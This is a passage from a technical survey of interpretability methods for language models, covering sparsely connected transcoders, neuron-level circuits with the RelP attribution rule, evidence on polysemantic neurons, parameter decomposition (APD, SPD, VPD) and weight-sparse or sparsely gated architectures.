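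The test model was Pythia-70M. As expected, reconstruction improved when the penalty allowed more connections. But error remained high even with few connections removed, because the masked pass has no error terms and mistakes accumulate from layer to layer. Many features also stopped activating during training, as they did in the ordinary CLTs and SAEs used for comparison. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked interpretable, but one feature for capitalised words after "of" still had 169 inputs, which is a lot to read. The researcher expected clear gains only below about 20 connections, and had not checked whether these features were any more informative than ordinary ones with their largest virtual weights.

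Memory is the main practical obstacle. With 10,000 features in each dictionary, each mask has 100 million entries, and every pair of an earlier and a later dictionary needs a mask. Total memory therefore grows with the square of both the number of features and the number of layers. The researcher suggested training without masks at first, then using activity statistics to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each feature. Memory would then grow linearly with the number of features, but this method could miss inhibitory connections for the same reason that TWERA does.

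This requirement is stricter than that of Jacobian SAEs, which can use different connections on each token, whereas a sparsely connected CLT must use one fixed set. In return, the connections hold across inputs, inhibitory connections can remain, and each feature's input within the masked pass is exactly the sum of its incoming attributions. The design falls short on reconstruction and uses the original model's attention patterns. The researcher did not test whether its connections predict the effects of interventions.

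Feature splitting is also a bigger problem when the set of connections is fixed. If a later feature responds to animals in general, but the dictionary has only separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, the later feature needs a connection from each one. If the dictionary also had an "animal" feature, the later feature would need just one connection. But an SAE can't include both kinds of feature at full strength without the double counting that Bushnaq described. The researcher thought that SAEs trained to represent features at several levels of detail might help, but accepted that the conflict could be fundamental.

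## Decompositions without a dictionary of activations

An SAE has trouble with "elephant" and "animal" because its features have to add up to the model's activations. Some researchers avoid this constraint by taking their units from the model itself. They use its MLP neurons as nodes, split its weight matrices into simple parts, or train a new model with so few active parts or connections that its units are easier to interpret.

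### Circuits made of neurons

*Sparse Feature Circuits* found that explaining subject-verb agreement took far more neurons than SAE features. Arora and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this gap came from how researchers had made the comparison.

An MLP computes its hidden activations, one per neuron, and multiplies them by a matrix to produce an output vector. Earlier comparisons treated this vector's coordinates as neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden activation separately, which is a reason to expect training to line features up with individual hidden neurons. That reason doesn't apply to the output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

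They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The researchers closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with an attribution rule called RelP. It runs the model as usual but changes how derivatives flow backwards. Like an attribution graph, it holds attention weights and normalisation scales constant. It also needs a rule for Llama's MLP neurons, which are gated, meaning that each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$:

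$$h=g\,\sigma(g)\,u,\qquad \sigma(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} .$$

RelP treats $\sigma(g)$ as a constant and halves the derivatives with respect to the two remaining factors, $g$ and $u$. Suppose $g=2$ and $u=3$, so that $\sigma(g)\approx0.88$ and $h\approx5.28$. RelP assigns 2.64 each to $g$ and $u$, which add up to $h$. Ordinary gradient × activation assigns them 6.54 and 5.28, which add up to more than twice $h$.

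The equal split is a convention, since removing either factor would remove the whole activation. But it keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer, and it takes one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten in this comparison.

Arora and colleagues chose circuits for each of four agreement templates using 300 pairs of prompts, then tested them on 40 new pairs by ablating neurons in the original model, so the test doesn't rely on RelP's approximations. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. With about 200, the circuit was almost perfectly faithful, and removing it eliminated almost all of the behaviour. These results matched those of the SAE circuits, which RelP improved only slightly or not at all.

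Unlike Marks and colleagues, they also tested the edges. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, ranked the direct connections between them, and removed the weakest. The best method reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, or roughly 100 incoming edges per neuron on average, so a circuit with few nodes can still have many edges.

Their second test repeats the Dallas example with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. RelP selected 257 neurons, after the researchers excluded 12 others by hand. They read automatic descriptions of the 257 and picked out 23 that fell into the same six groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. Steering changed the answer for every group except "state". In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the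 state instead of its capital.

Some neurons fit their group's name only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". The other 234 neurons also contribute to the answer, and the researchers list the size of such circuits as a limitation.

When the nodes are neurons, there is nothing to reconstruct, so the graph has no error nodes, and RelP's attributions add up correctly. However, the edges hold for only one prompt, because $\sigma(g)$ and the attention weights change with the input. The method also does not explain why a head attended where it did.

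### New evidence on polysemantic neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, argues that neurons that respond to several unrelated things, like the one Bricken and colleagues found, are uncommon in modern models. If most neurons were like that, readable neuron circuits would be surprising. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

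The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. For this reason, Cammarata describes the figure as a rough pointer.

The essay also reinterprets some of the early evidence for superposition, which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of them were. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that extend their role step by step. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually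 "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its effect can be simple even when it activates in varied contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

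Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' observation, because a neuron can fire in unrelated situations without contributing unrelated concepts at the same time, as the John neuron does. For attribution, this means the edges leaving a neuron may be easier to interpret than those entering it. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts.

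Neurons are also useful without a trained dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tests neurons more systematically. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The paper groups each neuron's activations into roles, according to the earlier units that caused them and the later units that used them. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were truly polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron,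 a language model could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles a neuron's usual triggers. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, though only where the neuron was strongly active.

Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But a small share of a large model can still be many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also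 rose with size in the other three families of dense models, by factors between 1.4 and 6.1.

By comparison, the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Haiku averages 235 active features per token, though it reproduces its model much less accurately. Neurons therefore do poorly on the requirement that few units be active on any one input, even if each neuron is easy to describe. A circuit for verb agreement can be small because it only has to explain the difference between two verb forms.

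Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to reconcile this evidence with the case for superposition. A model needs to compress information more in the residual stream than in its MLPs, and superposition in both places would cause too much interference. The overlapping features may therefore be in the stream. Neurons could then be good nodes, but the virtual weights between them would still include interference, because neurons communicate through the stream. Neurons may also be too coarse for some purposes, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases suggests.

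### Splitting the weights into components

Even if neurons are readable, a single skill may use many of them across several layers. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for mechanisms in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and learns components $P_c$ of the same length that add up to it. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, one component should ideally contain only those weights. Removing that component would change the output only when the model uses that fact.

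APD trains the components with three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{faithfulness}}&=\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*,\sum_c P_c\Big),\\
L_{\text{minimality}}&=D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),\\
L_{\text{simplicity}}&=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}.
\end{aligned}$$

"Faithfulness" here means that the components add up to the original weights. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's attribution, which is how much it contributes to the output on input $x$. It then builds a network with weights $\kappa(x)$ from only the components with the highest attributions, and $D$ measures how far this network's output is from the original's. In the simplicity loss, $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$'s weight matrix in layer $l$, and $p$ is between 0 and 1. This loss penalises components that involve many directions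 or layers. Without it, a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the other two losses.

Because the components must add up to the original weights, APD can avoid some of the errors that mislead an SAE. In the two-bit example, a layer copies two bits, so its weight matrix is the identity. One way to split it is to use one component per bit. To get a component for the combination (1, 1), we could instead write

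$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (1, 1) then needs only the first matrix, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) each need both. This split uses an average of 1.25 components over the four possible inputs, while the split by bits uses 1. Minimality therefore favours the split by bits, whereas the SAE's sparsity penalty favoured features for combinations.

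Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. The first was the toy model of superposition, where each component contained the weights for one feature, even though the features' directions overlap. The second network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and APD found a component for each function. The third extends the second to several layers, and single components again captured individual functions, including those that span layers.

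APD is too expensive for larger networks because every component has as many numbers as the network itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, reduces the cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^\top .$$

Each subcomponent reads from the direction $V_c$ and writes to the direction $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition. A second, trained network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$ at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. It can therefore remove part or all of a subcomponent with an importance of 0, but it leaves one with an importance of 1 intact. A further penalty keeps the importances low.

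Random removal is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose two subcomponents change an output by +5 and −5. Removing both has no effect, so neither would count as important under the simpler test. Random removal will often weaken one more than the other, which changes the output and shows that both matter. Random removal also discourages feature splitting. If training replaced one mechanism with many narrow copies and marked only one as important on each input, the random multipliers would leave the other copies partly on and make the output too large.

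SPD recovered known mechanisms in toy models and identified induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version of the induction task. Researchers then applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. But according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, none of this work tested removals chosen to do the most damage.

### Decomposing a whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds such worst-case removals to training, in a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which pushes training to separate unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit in one rank-one matrix. The researchers decomposed all of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters except its embedding and output matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 stayed in use, with an average of 205 needed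 per token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place. The last column gives the fraction of the model's original training compute at which it first reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

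The subcomponents that the method marks as important therefore leave out a noticeable part of what the model learned. They also have limited robustness to worst-case removals. When the researchers searched for the most damaging removals for 20 optimisation steps, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions had broken down completely. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but it is unclear how much robustness is enough.

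When researchers replaced all four MLPs and trained each method in its usual way, VPD had a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on matching objectives, although VPD did better on tests that differed from its training. A language model rated VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as transcoder features when subcomponents with importance below 0.1 were ignored.

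VPD and transcoders differ most clearly in feature splitting. Increasing VPD's capacity eightfold left the number of subcomponents in use almost unchanged, at 6,500 to 7,000, while transcoders used nearly every feature they were given. Linsefors, who co-authored the VPD paper, takes the small number of subcomponents as evidence against superposition in MLP neurons. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons but only about 10,000 subcomponents, including those in attention layers.

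VPD also decomposes attention, which most dictionaries leave out. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the inputs at the query and key positions, a head's score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents,

$$\sum_{c,c'}\left(V_{Q,c}\cdot x_q\right)\left(U_{Q,c}^\top R_\tau\,U_{K,c'}\right)\left(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_k\right),$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation that encodes the distance $\tau$ between the two positions. In the model's second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, so there are only 720 pairs to examine.

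One pair connects an earlier "it" with a form of the verb "to be". Another pair accounts for attention to recent tokens. Its subcomponents are important on over 96% of tokens and have large weights in several heads. Removing this pair from the scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head with a moderate or strong tendency to attend to them. Studying one head at a time could have missed that these heads share a mechanism.

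Subcomponents can also serve as nodes in attribution graphs, with gradient attributions as edges. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents such graphs for predicting gendered pronouns and closing brackets. While making them, the researchers found that worst-case ablation was important for identifying which nodes the output depends on, as they explain in a summary of the paper. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions.

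VPD directly trains for few active parts and for predictable results when unimportant parts are removed. Its subcomponents are the same on every prompt, but its edges still pass through the original neurons' nonlinearity, so their strength depends on the input. None of its losses limits the number of edges.

### Training models with few connections

Researchers can also train a model that is sparse from the start instead of decomposing an existing one. The sparse attention training described earlier does this for attention. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did it for the whole network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels and residual stream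 coordinates, and the edges are nonzero weights. Because most weights are zero, the model can't freely rotate its residual stream, so individual coordinates are more likely to have their own meaning.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a fixed target. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models with similar overall prediction loss.

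One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two first-layer MLP neurons, one that detects any quotation mark and one that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. This explains both where the head attends and what it copies, so for this task the circuit meets the attention requirement that most methods fail.

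Another circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that adding more text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the circuit than a readable diagram.

The main drawback of sparse models is the compute they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models with similar abilities. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser simplifies the circuits but worsens predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

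Studying a sparse model also explains only that model. To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained "bridges", which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one at each layer. The bridges can then carry a change to a sparse unit over to the dense model. These results are preliminary, and they again leave open whether the two models compute in the same way.

Sparsity in which neurons are active may be cheaper than sparsity in the weights. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces each MLP with a layer called sgatlin. From a large pool of neurons, a gating network selects a few for each token, and the layer computes

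$$y(x)=\sum_{i:\,g_i\neq0}g_i\left(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot x\right)w_i^{\text{out}} .$$

The neurons have no activation function, so the layer is linear once the gates $g_i$ are fixed. It resembles a mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) in which every transform has rank one, except that it is part of the model, not an approximation of part of it. Each layer adds several such sums, with eight neurons active in each. The gating network splits its scores into two lists and assigns each neuron a pair of entries, one from each list, so choosing among a million neurons takes only 2,000 scores.

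At four compute budgets, models with these layers predicted text better than models with standard MLPs and were competitive with other mixture-of-experts designs. Sparsity therefore did not reduce performance at a given amount of compute, but the models needed many more parameters, and even the largest budget ($6\times10^{18}$ operations) was tiny by commercial standards. Adding an activation function worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

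Active neurons could serve as features here. With the gates and attention weights fixed, neuron $i$ contributes

$$g_i\left(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot x\right)\left(w_j^{\text{in}}\cdot w_i^{\text{out}}\right)$$

to the input of a later neuron $j$ through the residual stream. This is an activation times a fixed virtual weight, as in a transcoder, but without any reconstruction error. These weights can still include interference, since nothing in training makes them sparse.

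Schug compared whole sets of active neurons in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, rather than drawing such graphs. For the word "dog", the most similar sets from other stories included ones for "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse". For the name "Max", most of the similar sets were for other names. For "wore", even the closest sets had no obvious connection to the word. Intervening on these sets affected the model's recall of facts, so they contribute to its answers.

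The gates depend on the input, as attention weights do, so holding them fixed hides why the model selected those neurons. Removing an earlier neuron could also change which later ones the gating network selects, as happens with features in a TopK SAE. A graph with fixed gates would not show that change.
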